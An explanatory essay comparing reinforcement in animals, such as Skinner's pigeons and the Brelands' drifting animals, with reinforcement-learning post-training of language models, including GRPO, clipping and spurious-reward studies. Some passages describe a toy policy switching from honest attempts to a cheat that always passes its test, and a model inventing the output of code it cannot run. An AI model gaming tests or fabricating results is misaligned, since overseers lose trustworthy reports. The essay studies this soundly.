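# Why rewarded behaviors become exaggerated under reinforcement, in animals and in language models

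## Reinforcement in animals and in language models

In reinforcement, a consequence such as food or a high score makes the behavior before it more likely. Animal trainers use it daily, and AI developers use a mathematical form of it to turn language models, which start out as predictors of text, into assistants. Both run into similar problems. The animal or model learns the rewarded behavior, then exaggerates it, settles into one fixed form of it, or produces it in situations where it was never rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such case, a rise in goblin metaphors across several models, to a reward that applied only to a single playful personality.

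Psychologists developed a vocabulary for such changes by studying animals. Most of it carries over to language models, with some adjustments.

### Teaching a dog to raise a paw

Suppose an owner wants a dog to raise a front paw on request. The owner waits until the dog happens to lift a paw, then immediately gives the dog a piece of sausage. If the dog lifts its paw more often afterward, the sausage has reinforced the lifting. Reinforcement refers to this effect on behavior, regardless of how the dog feels about the sausage.

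The contingency is the rule that determines which behavior earns the food. Oxford University Press' *Glossary* of learning theory defines a contingency as the "if-then" relationship between two events. For example, if a dog lifts its paw, then it gets sausage. If the owner gives it sausage every two minutes regardless of what it does, there is no contingency between lifting the paw and getting food.

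Topography is the "form and physical characteristics" of a response, in the wording of a Penn State World Campus course. For the dog, this means which paw it lifts, how high, how fast and for how long. Topography and frequency can change separately. A dog may repeat the same lift twice as often, or lift its paw much higher without doing so more often.

Many useful responses never occur by chance, so the owner cannot just wait for them. Shaping solves this by rewarding successive approximations to the target. According to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, the word first appeared in *How to Teach Animals*, a 1951 article by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner explains how to get a dog to hold its head unusually high, and the same method works for lifting a paw. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises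 above it. Soon the dog raises its head above the line more often, and the trainer moves to a slightly higher line. The method depends on variation in how high the dog lifts its head or paw. Once most lifts reach ten centimeters, a few will reach thirteen, and the trainer can begin to reward only those.

Skinner warns that delaying the reward by even one second destroys much of its effect. He therefore has the trainer first pair the sound of a clicker with food, then click at the moment the animal makes the desired response. He also warns that a trainer who moves too fast and withholds reward for too long may lose the response already gained and have to train it again.

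People also shape behavior without meaning to. Skinner's example is a busy mother who answers her child only when the child raises its voice. The child becomes louder on average, and the mother gets used to the new level and then responds only to even louder calls. She is reinforcing loudness, although she never wanted a loud child.

When reward stops, the behavior declines, which psychologists call extinction. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* reports that disconnecting the feeder brought the pecking rate of Skinner's pigeons back to its original level or even below it. But how long an animal persists without reward depends on more than the number of unrewarded attempts. In *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs' responses in inequity paradigms*, McGetrick, Peters and colleagues (2023) tested 20 pet dogs that already gave a paw on command. An experimenter asked each dog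 for its paw up to 30 times in a session, and ended the session early if the dog ignored eleven requests in a row. In some unrewarded sessions, she dropped a piece of food into a box after each request. In others, she moved the food toward an empty spot and then back to the bowl. Ten of the dogs gave up sooner beside a rewarded partner dog than beside the empty spot, and these ten also gave the paw fewer times when the food went into the box than when it returned to the bowl. The researchers suggest that the dogs kept going longer when the food looked attainable. The evidence is modest because it comes from only these ten dogs, which were selected based on their earlier results.

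### How post-training rewards a language model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant or agent, and reinforcement learning is a large part of it. During post-training, researchers call the model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the loop that most methods share.

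The policy receives a prompt, such as a user's request for comments on a poem, and generates several answers, called rollouts. The answers differ because the program draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities. This randomness provides different behaviors to reinforce, as chance movements do in the dog.

Next, each rollout receives a score. For qualities that are a matter of judgment, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on comparisons between answers to stand in for a human judge. For mathematics or code, an automatic check can test whether the answer is correct. Lambert notes that the same learning algorithms work with both kinds of reward.

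The training program then converts scores into advantages. An advantage states how much better a rollout did than some baseline, and in one widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the baseline is the average score of all the rollouts for the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four comments on the poem score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. If the scores were instead 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the best comment would have a slightly higher advantage, about +1.73, even though it beat the others by only 0.02. Some researchers leave out the division because it biases training toward prompts on which the scores barely differ.

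Finally the weights change. The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine its output, and the basic update is

change in weights ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in this direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way. In GRPO every token of an answer gets the same advantage. If the winning comment on the poem opened with a compliment and went on to repair the meter, the update raises the probability of both, whichever of them earned the score. Other methods use an additional network to estimate a separate advantage for each token.

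Two techniques restrain this process. The first, clipping, limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. With a limit of 20 percent, for example, training stops raising the probability of a well-scored token once the token is 1.2 times as likely as it was at sampling. Clipping does not cap the total movement, because the next batch starts from the updated policy.

The second device, the KL penalty, does act on the total. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and charge the policy for moving away from it, so that training maximizes

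average reward − β × KL(policy, frozen copy)

The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become since the start of training, averaged over the policy's own answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes ln 10, or about 2.3, and the developer's choice of β determines how heavily each unit is penalized. The penalty applies to both wanted and unwanted changes. It has also become less common, and Lambert reports that many recipes for training models to reason omit it entirely.

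### Proxies

A proxy is a measurable feature that a trainer rewards in place of what the trainer wants. The line on the wall is a proxy if the owner wants a wave that guests will find charming. In post-training, the usual proxy is the reward model's score, which stands in for how useful an answer will be to the people who read it. Lambert describes this score as at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs. He connects the problem to Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. Automatic checks leave a smaller gap between the proxy and the goal, but a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong.

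### Overshoot, narrowing and spread

A rewarded trait has become a caricature when it has overshot, narrowed or spread relative to what the trainer wanted. A trait overshoots when its average moves too far, as when the dog's paw shoots up to ear height. It narrows when its variety shrinks, as when the paw always traces the same stiff arc. It spreads when it appears where nobody rewarded it, as when the dog puts its paw on every visitor.

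"Caricature" already has a somewhat different use in research on language models. *CoMPosT* (2023) examines what happens when a model imitates a type of person, and builds on a 1975 definition of a caricature as "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms". A caricature in this sense exaggerates the features that set its subject apart, which makes the subject easier to identify. This resembles overshoot, but the exaggeration is measured against the subject being portrayed, whereas overshoot in a rewarded trait is measured against what the trainer intended. A rewarded trait can also narrow or spread without any single instance looking exaggerated.

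The number of compliments per answer is a convenient example. It concerns the manner of a response more than its content, and *Product, UX, and Model Character*, a chapter of Lambert's book, calls training of this kind character training. A developer might want roughly one compliment, with some variation, when a user shares a draft, and none when a user asks for a fact. Each row of the table is a histogram of 100 answers, with invented figures.

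| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts, as wanted | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Drafts, after overshoot | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Drafts, after narrowing | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Facts, as wanted | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts, after spread | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With overshoot alone, the whole histogram for drafts shifts two places to the right and keeps its shape. The answers become too complimentary but vary as much as before. Narrowing leaves the average at 1.1 but puts nearly all the answers in one column, so a developer who tracked only the average would see nothing wrong. If the trait only spreads, the histogram for drafts does not change, and the problem shows only in answers to factual questions, where compliments are out of place.

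These distinctions can be hard to see in measurements. If the developer pools the two kinds of prompt in equal numbers, spread alone raises the overall average from 0.55 to 0.8, which looks like a mild overshoot. A histogram of counts also doesn't show narrowing in the wording, because the number of compliments could vary as widely as before even if every compliment had become the same phrase.

### Differences between the two learners

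Food works as a reinforcer only for a hungry animal. *Machine Psychology* calls a condition like food deprivation an establishing operation, meaning something that changes how well a consequence reinforces. Skinner's dog keeps touching its target only while it is hungry, so every session of animal training has a natural end. A language model has no appetite that a high score could satisfy. Its learning can stall when every rollout in a group gets the same score, because all the advantages are then zero, but learning resumes at full strength on the next prompt where the scores differ.

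The learners also bring different histories to training. A dog has habits that evolution gave its species and others that it learned during its own life. Psychologists use the term preparedness for how easy an animal's evolutionary history makes it to learn a particular response. A model has its pretraining distribution, the probabilities it learned from text that people wrote for other purposes. In both cases, the starting point determines which behaviors can be rewarded. A trainer cannot reinforce a movement the dog never makes, and post-training cannot make a kind of answer more likely if neither it nor anything similar appears in the rollouts.

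The baseline in post-training is a number that the program computes and the developer can inspect, whereas a trainer can only infer a dog's expectation from its behavior. The difference is one of degree, because animals also compare rewards with expectations. A dog that has come to expect a large reward reacts less to a small one, which psychologists call a negative contrast effect, and many theories of conditioning rest on prediction error, the gap between the outcome an animal expects and the one it gets. Because the baseline in post-training is the group average, reward is also strictly relative, so a poor answer becomes more likely if the others in its group were worse, and a good answer becomes less likely if the others were better.

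Extinction therefore works differently in language models. When the dog no longer gets sausage for lifting its paw, it eventually stops lifting it. If a developer removes the reward for compliments and the remaining scores are unrelated to them, the advantages no longer make compliments more or less likely, so the habit may persist. To reduce it, answers with compliments have to score worse than answers without them, or a KL penalty has to pull the policy back toward a starting point where compliments were rarer.

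A dog keeps learning throughout its life, so guests who ignore it when it offers its paw help extinguish the habit. Developers, however, normally freeze a language model's weights at release. The model can still follow an instruction to stop flattering within a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Users who ignore its compliments do not change those weights unless the developer collects their reactions and trains the model again.

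## How reward strengthens behavior it does not require

Reward can strengthen a behavior that does nothing to earn it. In the classic example, pigeons received food at regular intervals, whatever they did, and developed odd rituals between feedings. Psychologists call such behavior superstitious. A language model can likewise pick up a habit that never affected its scores. In both fields, the first explanations relied on accidents that training amplified, and later work gave more weight to what the learner already tended to do.

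### Skinner's clock-fed pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner kept eight pigeons at 75 percent of their normal weight so that they would be hungry. Each bird spent a few minutes a day in a cage where a food hopper swung into reach for five seconds at a time. A clock operated the hopper, usually every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird did.

Six of the eight birds developed a repeated movement so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted it. One bird turned counterclockwise around the cage, two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body from side to side, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these movements to any noticeable degree before the feedings began.

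He explained the rituals by a feedback loop. Suppose the hopper appears just as a pigeon happens to turn left. The food makes left turns more likely, just as it would if the turn had caused the food to appear. The pigeon is then more likely to be turning left when the hopper next appears, which strengthens the habit again. For the loop to continue, the next feeding only has to arrive before unrewarded turns extinguish the habit.

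Skinner expected short intervals between feedings to work best, because food that comes soon is more likely to follow the same behavior twice. Two seconds after a feeding, a pigeon is nearly always near the hopper and facing it. After ten seconds it could be anywhere in the cage, doing any number of things. In his experiments, 15 seconds worked very well and one minute much less so, although one established ritual showed no sign of weakening when he lengthened the interval to two minutes.

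Skinner fed one bird once a minute, and its ritual grew over time. It began as a sharp movement of the head to the left, then became more energetic until the whole body turned and the bird took a step or two. After many hours, the step had become the main part of the ritual, a well-defined hop from the right foot to the left. The larger movement brought no more food than the small one had. Skinner's loop explains why a movement would persist, but not why it would grow instead of shrinking.

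Skinner then turned off the clock, and the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. When he restarted the clock, the hop came back. After he extinguished the hop a second time and resumed the free food, the bird developed a different ritual, walking about the cage, and the hop never returned. This fits his account, since the food could easily have reinforced a different behavior by chance the second time.

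The report is only five pages long and quite informal. In the encyclopedia entry *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, Steele (2019) notes that the report omits the number of sessions, the method of identifying responses and how closely each ritual coincided with food. Skinner also made a concession that later became important, writing that a clock set to 15 seconds in effect rewards the limited set of things that pigeons often do 15 seconds after eating.

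### Two replications that disputed the feedback loop

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded what pigeons did in each second between feedings. Four birds received food regardless of their behavior, every 12 seconds in one phase and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another. Two of these birds and two new ones were put on a schedule in which food came only after a peck at a lighted key. An observer logged 16 kinds of behavior by pressing buttons, and some birds had more than a hundred sessions on a single schedule.

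Once the birds' behavior had settled, it fell into two classes. Interim activities, including turning, flapping the wings and pecking at the floor, occurred soon after a feeding and differed from bird to bird. The terminal response began later, about six to eight seconds after food on the 12-second schedule, and usually continued until the next feeding. On that schedule, all four birds developed the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

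Both classes are hard to explain with Skinner's loop. The interim activities were rarely in progress when food arrived, so accidental pairing with food could hardly have strengthened them. The terminal response was often not the behavior that had coincided with food most frequently. One inexperienced bird spent most of its first seven sessions with its head in the feeder opening, so food repeatedly arrived while its head was there. By Skinner's account, this habit should have kept getting stronger, but in the eighth session the bird abruptly switched to pecking at the wall, which it had not done in earlier sessions. Three of the four birds began by favoring the feeder opening and later abandoned it.

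The birds went through much the same sequence of activities whether they had to peck for food or received it free. The researchers suggest that requiring a peck mainly determined where the birds pecked.

Staddon and Simmelhag considered stimulus substitution, an explanation drawn from Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. Food makes pigeons peck, so when food comes at predictable times, pigeons may start to peck before it arrives. They thought this described most of their birds but was incomplete, partly because it doesn't explain why the birds pecked at a wall. They proposed instead that one set of principles explains which behaviors an animal produces in a situation, based on its species and its history, and another explains how reward eliminates some of those behaviors. They compared the process to natural selection, which also acts only on variation that already exists. They saw the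 same process in animals trained by Keller and Marian Breland, in which food-getting habits displaced the tricks the Brelands had taught.

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas tried to resolve the disagreement with nine experiments. They used a larger chamber, so that nearby walls would not determine which way a pigeon faced, and normally fed the birds every 15 seconds, 40 times a day for 20 days. In the first experiment, all four pigeons behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the feeder, then returned to the wall it was on, where they bobbed their heads, swung their necks, stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched at it. This wall behavior emerged within the first two sessions. It included most of the movements on Skinner's list, though he had attributed different movements to different birds.

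The wall behavior did not include pecking, which is also evidence against stimulus substitution. A few birds did peck later. In an experiment that ran for 50 sessions, two of four birds eventually pecked in about a fifth of the observations, but they still spent more time on other wall behavior.

Four of the experiments tested directly whether accidental reward was responsible. Each used four birds.

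| What the experimenters did | What Skinner's loop predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then fed them all by the clock | The trained act persists, because it coincides with food most often | The trained act faded quickly and wall behavior replaced it |
| Stopped the food for 12 sessions, then restarted the clock | A different ritual may well take over | The usual wall behavior returned |
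| Fed experienced birds as soon as they had spent three seconds near the feeder | Wall behavior increases sharply | It did not increase consistently |
| Withheld food from new birds that were near the feeder | Wall behavior fails to take hold | All four developed it; one kept it up, and the others shifted toward standing aside or circling |

The position of the feeder had a much larger effect. When Timberlake and Lucas moved it to the middle of the floor, two of the four birds walked around it with their heads toward the ground, as pigeons do when they search for scattered grain. The researchers concluded that Skinner's explanation was wrong, and that frequent food brings out ready-made food-getting behaviors, with the surroundings determining which ones appear. They could only guess at the natural function of the wall behavior, which resembles the begging of young pigeons.

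### What is left of Skinner's account

The replications confirm that free food changes behavior, often dramatically, and that the resulting behavior is uniform and rigid. On the free schedules, each of Staddon and Simmelhag's birds settled into a few typical sequences, usually three or four. An activity was sometimes missing from a sequence but never occurred out of order. The replications contradict the idea that accident selects the behavior.

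Accidental reward may still explain some of the behavior. Timberlake and Lucas's birds had recognizable individual styles, with some scratching more and others bobbing more intensely. Birds that had learned to turn in circles continued to move around more than those that had learned to peck. The researchers also could not rule out that food brings out the wall behavior and accidental reward then maintains it. They argue against this explanation because accidents would make the birds less alike over time, whereas their impression was that behavior started out more variable and then converged. They acknowledge that they had no precise measurement of this.

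The hopping bird is harder to interpret. Staddon and Simmelhag classify its hop as a terminal response because it became more frequent as the next feeding approached. Stepping from side to side is also part of the wall behavior that Timberlake and Lucas saw in nearly all their birds. The head movement may therefore have grown into a hop because a common pigeon behavior was emerging in full, not because reward kept strengthening an accidental movement. Timberlake and Lucas similarly suspect that the change from hopping to walking was a switch between related patterns. One bird is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

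### Why the commoner of two equally good behaviors gains

In post-training, a feedback loop of the general kind Skinner had in mind follows from the mathematics. A language model assigns a number called a logit to each option, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the logit of option i and pᵢ is its probability. In a real model the options are tokens. In a series of toy models, Geodesic, a group that studies AI alignment, instead treats whole behaviors as the options and gives each its own logit.

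If option i earns reward rᵢ, the average reward is J = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ, and training moves each logit in the direction that increases J. Raising θᵢ slightly has two effects. It increases pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and it reduces every other probability pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Adding up the consequences for the average reward gives

∂J/∂θᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)rᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} pᵢpⱼrⱼ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

The change in an option's logit is thus proportional to the option's probability multiplied by its advantage over the average reward, rᵢ − J. Two options with the same reward have the same advantage, so the more probable one gets the larger update.

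Suppose a model can answer a question well with a compliment, well without one, or poorly. A good answer earns a reward of 1, with or without the compliment, and a poor one earns 0. The average reward is 0.5, and one step of size 1 has the following effect.

| | Good, with compliment | Good, without compliment | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
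| Change in logit | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Probability after | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Both kinds of good answer become more common, as the developer wanted. But the ratio of complimentary to plain good answers rises from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^(0.15 − 0.10), or about 1.58. The compliment does not affect the reward, but its share of good answers grows because more of them already included it.

The effect is small in a single step, but it accumulates. The logarithm of the ratio grows at a rate equal to the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by 1 − J, the probability of a poor answer in this example. Geodesic proves that the ratio keeps rising as long as a worse option remains. If training continues from the same starting point in very small steps, the ratio reaches about 4.8 when poor answers fall to 1 percent, and about 13 when they fall to 0.1 percent. At that point, about 93 percent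 of good answers contain a compliment, up from 60 percent at the start.

The loop depends on the two good options being exactly tied. Geodesic also models a case in which an honest attempt at a task gets an average reward of 0.8, because the model can't solve every problem, while a cheat that always passes the test gets 1. If cheating starts out rare enough, the policy first settles on honest attempts, but with enough further training it switches to the cheat because the reward is higher. In this setup, a head start can permanently suppress an equally rewarded behavior but only delays one with a higher reward.

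Scoring programs usually evaluate only the final output, so many features of a model's behavior could vary without affecting its reward. Geodesic's example is an agent that might complete tasks either to help or to score well. If both motives lead to the same actions in training, the one that starts out stronger comes to dominate, and the reward curves look the same whichever it is. The choice of starting checkpoint is therefore important.

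### How small samples lock in accidents

The formula above describes the average update. If complimentary and plain answers start out equally common, it keeps them equally common. A training program, however, only sees the rollouts it happens to draw. With a group of K rollouts, of which nᵢ are of type i, the change in the logit is

(nᵢ ÷ K) × (rᵢ − group average)

Suppose the probabilities are 0.25 for each kind of good answer and 0.5 for a poor one, and a group of four rollouts happens to contain two good answers with compliments and two poor answers. The average reward is 0.5. The logit for complimentary answers rises by 0.25 and the logit for poor answers falls by 0.25, while the logit for plain good answers does not change because none were drawn. After one step of size 1, complimentary answers are about 1.28 times as likely as plain ones, so they are more likely to be drawn and reinforced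 again in later groups.

Such accidents are common in small groups. A group of four contains no plain good answer nearly a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), while for a group of 64 the chance is about one in a hundred million. In Geodesic's simulations, when many runs start from a tie, small groups and large steps leave the final policies widely scattered, with some runs producing almost only one good behavior and some almost only the other. Larger groups and smaller steps keep more of the runs near an even mix.

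These simulations fit Skinner's account better than his pigeons did, because identical learners under identical rewards end up with different habits depending on the early random draws. Geodesic warns that toy models don't prove the same thing happens in language models. In a real network the behaviors share weights, so training on one kind of good answer also affects the other. Real batches also contain many different prompts, which should average out some of the chance effects. As a direct test, Geodesic proposes first teaching a model an irrelevant habit, such as calling code bugs "goblins", and then checking whether the habit survives reinforcement learning that neither rewards nor penalizes it.

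### Why random reward is the counterpart of free food

When every rollout gets the same reward, which might seem the closest equivalent of Skinner's procedure, a model trained with a baseline learns nothing because every advantage is zero.

Skinner's pigeons, by contrast, received food at some moments and not at others, so whatever a bird was doing at feeding time seemed to be rewarded more than what it had done a few seconds earlier. Noisy reward is the counterpart in post-training: some rollouts score higher than others for reasons unrelated to their content. In the simplest version, the program sets each rollout's reward by flipping a coin.

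Even then, Skinner's loop does not start by itself. In his account, a single feeding could outweigh many unfed repetitions, so a frequent behavior was strengthened overall. When rewards are coin flips measured against a baseline, a behavior that appears in most rollouts receives most of the chance rewards above the baseline and most of those below it, and on average their effects cancel. Each update still moves the policy in some direction, so the policy should wander, but there is no obvious reason for it to wander toward anything useful.

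### Language models trained on coin flips

In one widely discussed experiment, a model seemed to do just that. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from 2024 that specializes in mathematics, on a set of math problems. They varied only the rule that assigned the reward. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which it had scored 49.4 percent before training.

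| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Randomly rewarding 70 percent, 30 percent or even 0.1 percent of rollouts, instead of 50 percent, also eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points. When the probability of reward was zero, every rollout got the same reward and the model did not change, as expected from the mathematics.

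The researchers traced much of the gain to a habit the model already had. In 65 percent of its answers, it wrote a short Python program and then made up the output, because it could not run code. These answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the rest. After training on coin-flip rewards, which did not depend on whether an answer used Python, the share of answers with Python rose to as much as 95.6 percent. When the researchers made the untrained model begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points, which supports the idea that the habit itself helped.

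When the reward instead depended on correct answers, Python use rose sharply at first, then gradually declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. An informative reward could thus reverse the early exaggeration, whereas the coin flips provided no signal to reverse it.

As with the pigeons, the effect of an uninformative reward depended on the habits a model already had. Llama and OLMo models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, had other habits, and their scores mostly stayed flat or fell when the reward was random or wrong. One version of OLMo wrote code in 98 percent of its answers, but only 21 percent of the answers with code were correct, compared with 40 percent of those without. Rewarding this model for wrong answers or for formatting alone lowered its score. When answers containing Python no longer earned a reward, its score rose by 5.5 points with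 the wrong-answer reward and 8.9 points with the formatting reward.

### The dispute over clipping

If random rewards cancel out on average, something else must have made the model's most common behavior even more common. Shao and colleagues suggest clipping, which limits how far training pushes up a token's probability, in proportion to where it started. With a limit of 20 percent, a token that starts at 1 percent gets no further push beyond 1.2 percent. A token that starts at 90 percent can't reach its limit, which would be 108 percent. Clipping therefore restricts how much rare tokens gain from random rewards but not how much common tokens gain, so the common ones become more likely on balance.

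To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. The reliable gain and the steady increase in Python use both disappeared. But the runs without clipping were unstable, and some improved considerably depending on the random seed, so the original June 2025 paper left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and add that such gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

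Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with similar settings and found nearly the opposite. Performance often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1 percent of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. That calculation isn't decisive, because it compares only size. A small effect that always pushes in the same direction adds up over many updates, while larger random effects tend to cancel out. The training runs are better evidence than the calculation, but the two groups' runs gave conflicting results.

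Chen and colleagues found that clipping consistently reduced the variety of the model's outputs. They measured the policy's entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more outputs. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The standard training algorithm, which uses clipping, therefore narrowed the model's behavior in this experiment even though the rewards favored no output over another. This narrowing makes a model more reliable on problems it usually solves, but it may make the model settle on a wrong approach to problems it usually fails.

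### The dispute over contaminated test data

Other researchers doubted the scores themselves. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and had it continue the text. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems and answered 53.6 percent correctly. For Llama3.1-8B the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. Qwen could not complete any problems from a benchmark published after its release. The MATH-500 problems had evidently been in its pretraining data.

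Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had merely helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. Some of the apparent gain came from Qwen learning to cope with the official chat format, which had made it score much lower before training.

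The results of Shao and colleagues partly agree with this. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were written after the models' training cutoff, rewarding something other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage.

Chen and colleagues reply that contamination cannot be the whole explanation. A smaller Qwen math model, which may also be contaminated, did not make similar gains from random rewards. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model did improve, from 65.6 to 76.6 percent in 100 steps without clipping, before the run collapsed. They argue that the effect depends on how often the model is already right, since random rewards do less damage when most rollouts are correct. However, they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the base model and the teacher of this Llama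 model. Their comparison suggests that contamination is not enough to produce a gain, but it doesn't show that a gain is possible without it.

Both accounts can explain why random rewards failed on the new arithmetic problems. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of memorized answers, while on Chen and colleagues' account, the problems may simply have been too hard for the model. Trying random rewards on new problems that the model already mostly solves would help distinguish the two accounts.

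More recent work has not settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favors memorization as the explanation and searches Qwen's layers for a switch from reasoning to retrieval. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable rewards, treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It also warns that any reward can look useful when the benchmark is older than the model.

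*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to study the starting model. In one experiment, two OLMo-2 checkpoints trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, but one changed more than the other. In another, the questions were random tokens, and the outcome depended heavily on whether they came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behavior without help from the reward, and some of the random updates then reinforce that behavior.

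## Why trained behavior drifts back to older habits

Skinner's pigeons got food regardless of their rituals, but other animals develop habits that lose them food. They learn a behavior that earns a reward, perform it well for a while, and then gradually shift toward what their species naturally does when looking for food. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner who trained animals for exhibits and television commercials, called this instinctive drift.

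Language models also have older habits from pretraining, and reward often makes one of them dominant. How closely this resembles instinctive drift depends largely on whether the habit lowers the model's reward.

### The Brelands' animals

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes failures in training more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. In one planned exhibit, a chicken only had to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds to get food. More than half of the chickens began to scratch at the platform, and they scratched more persistently when the wait was longer. The Brelands turned this into a "dancing chicken" act, in which a bird could make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour day.

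The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box. It soon learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes, and dipped them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing got worse although it earned nothing, and the Brelands gave up on the exhibit.

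Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each portion of food. At first a pig would run back and forth eagerly and deposit each coin neatly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to carry four coins about 6 feet.

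Another group of chickens had to peck a toy capsule off the end of a slide so that it reached a customer. About 20 percent of the birds began to grab the capsules, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor. This brought no food, yet some birds dragged in more than half of their capsules. The problem almost never appeared until the capsules came rolling down the slide instead of lying still.

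The paper is four pages long and anecdotal. The Brelands picked their examples more or less at random from many such failures, and they report no session-by-session records or comparison groups. Later laboratory experiments with rats reproduced the basic effect.

### Why the drift troubled the law of effect

The law of effect comes from Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who studied how cats learn to escape from puzzle boxes. In his version, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected to the situation and more likely to recur in it (quoted in Lewon and Domjan, 2026, *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*).

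Under this law, the pigs should have carried their coins straight to the bank more often and rooted less, because the direct trip got them food sooner. Rooting also takes more effort, and psychologists generally expected animals to settle on the easiest way to get a reward.

Skinner's idea of accidental reward could partly explain the drift. A pig that rooted at its coin still deposited it eventually, so food did follow the rooting. But carrying the coin directly brought the same food sooner, and a chicken that dragged a capsule into its cage got no food. The Brelands accepted accidental reward as a possible explanation only for the dancing chicken, whose scratching did not delay its food.

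They also considered whether the pigs were not hungry enough to work. They made a pig much hungrier, which should have made food a stronger reinforcer, but the rooting grew stronger and the pig worked so slowly that it did not get enough to eat in a day.

This makes more sense if hunger strengthens an animal's whole repertoire for getting food, including rooting. The Brelands pointed out that each species had drifted toward its own way of getting food. Chickens scratch the ground before eating and pound seed pods and insects to break or kill them. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, which can remove the shell of a crayfish. The Brelands concluded that psychologists were wrong to treat an animal as a blank slate, to ignore differences between species, and to assume that any response is about equally easy to attach to any stimulus.

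The Brelands continued to train animals with food. In a 2001 interview published by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland said that many behavior analysts, at first including Skinner, mistook their paper for a rejection of operant conditioning, the kind of learning in which an animal's own acts earn the reward.

### How a coin comes to be treated like food

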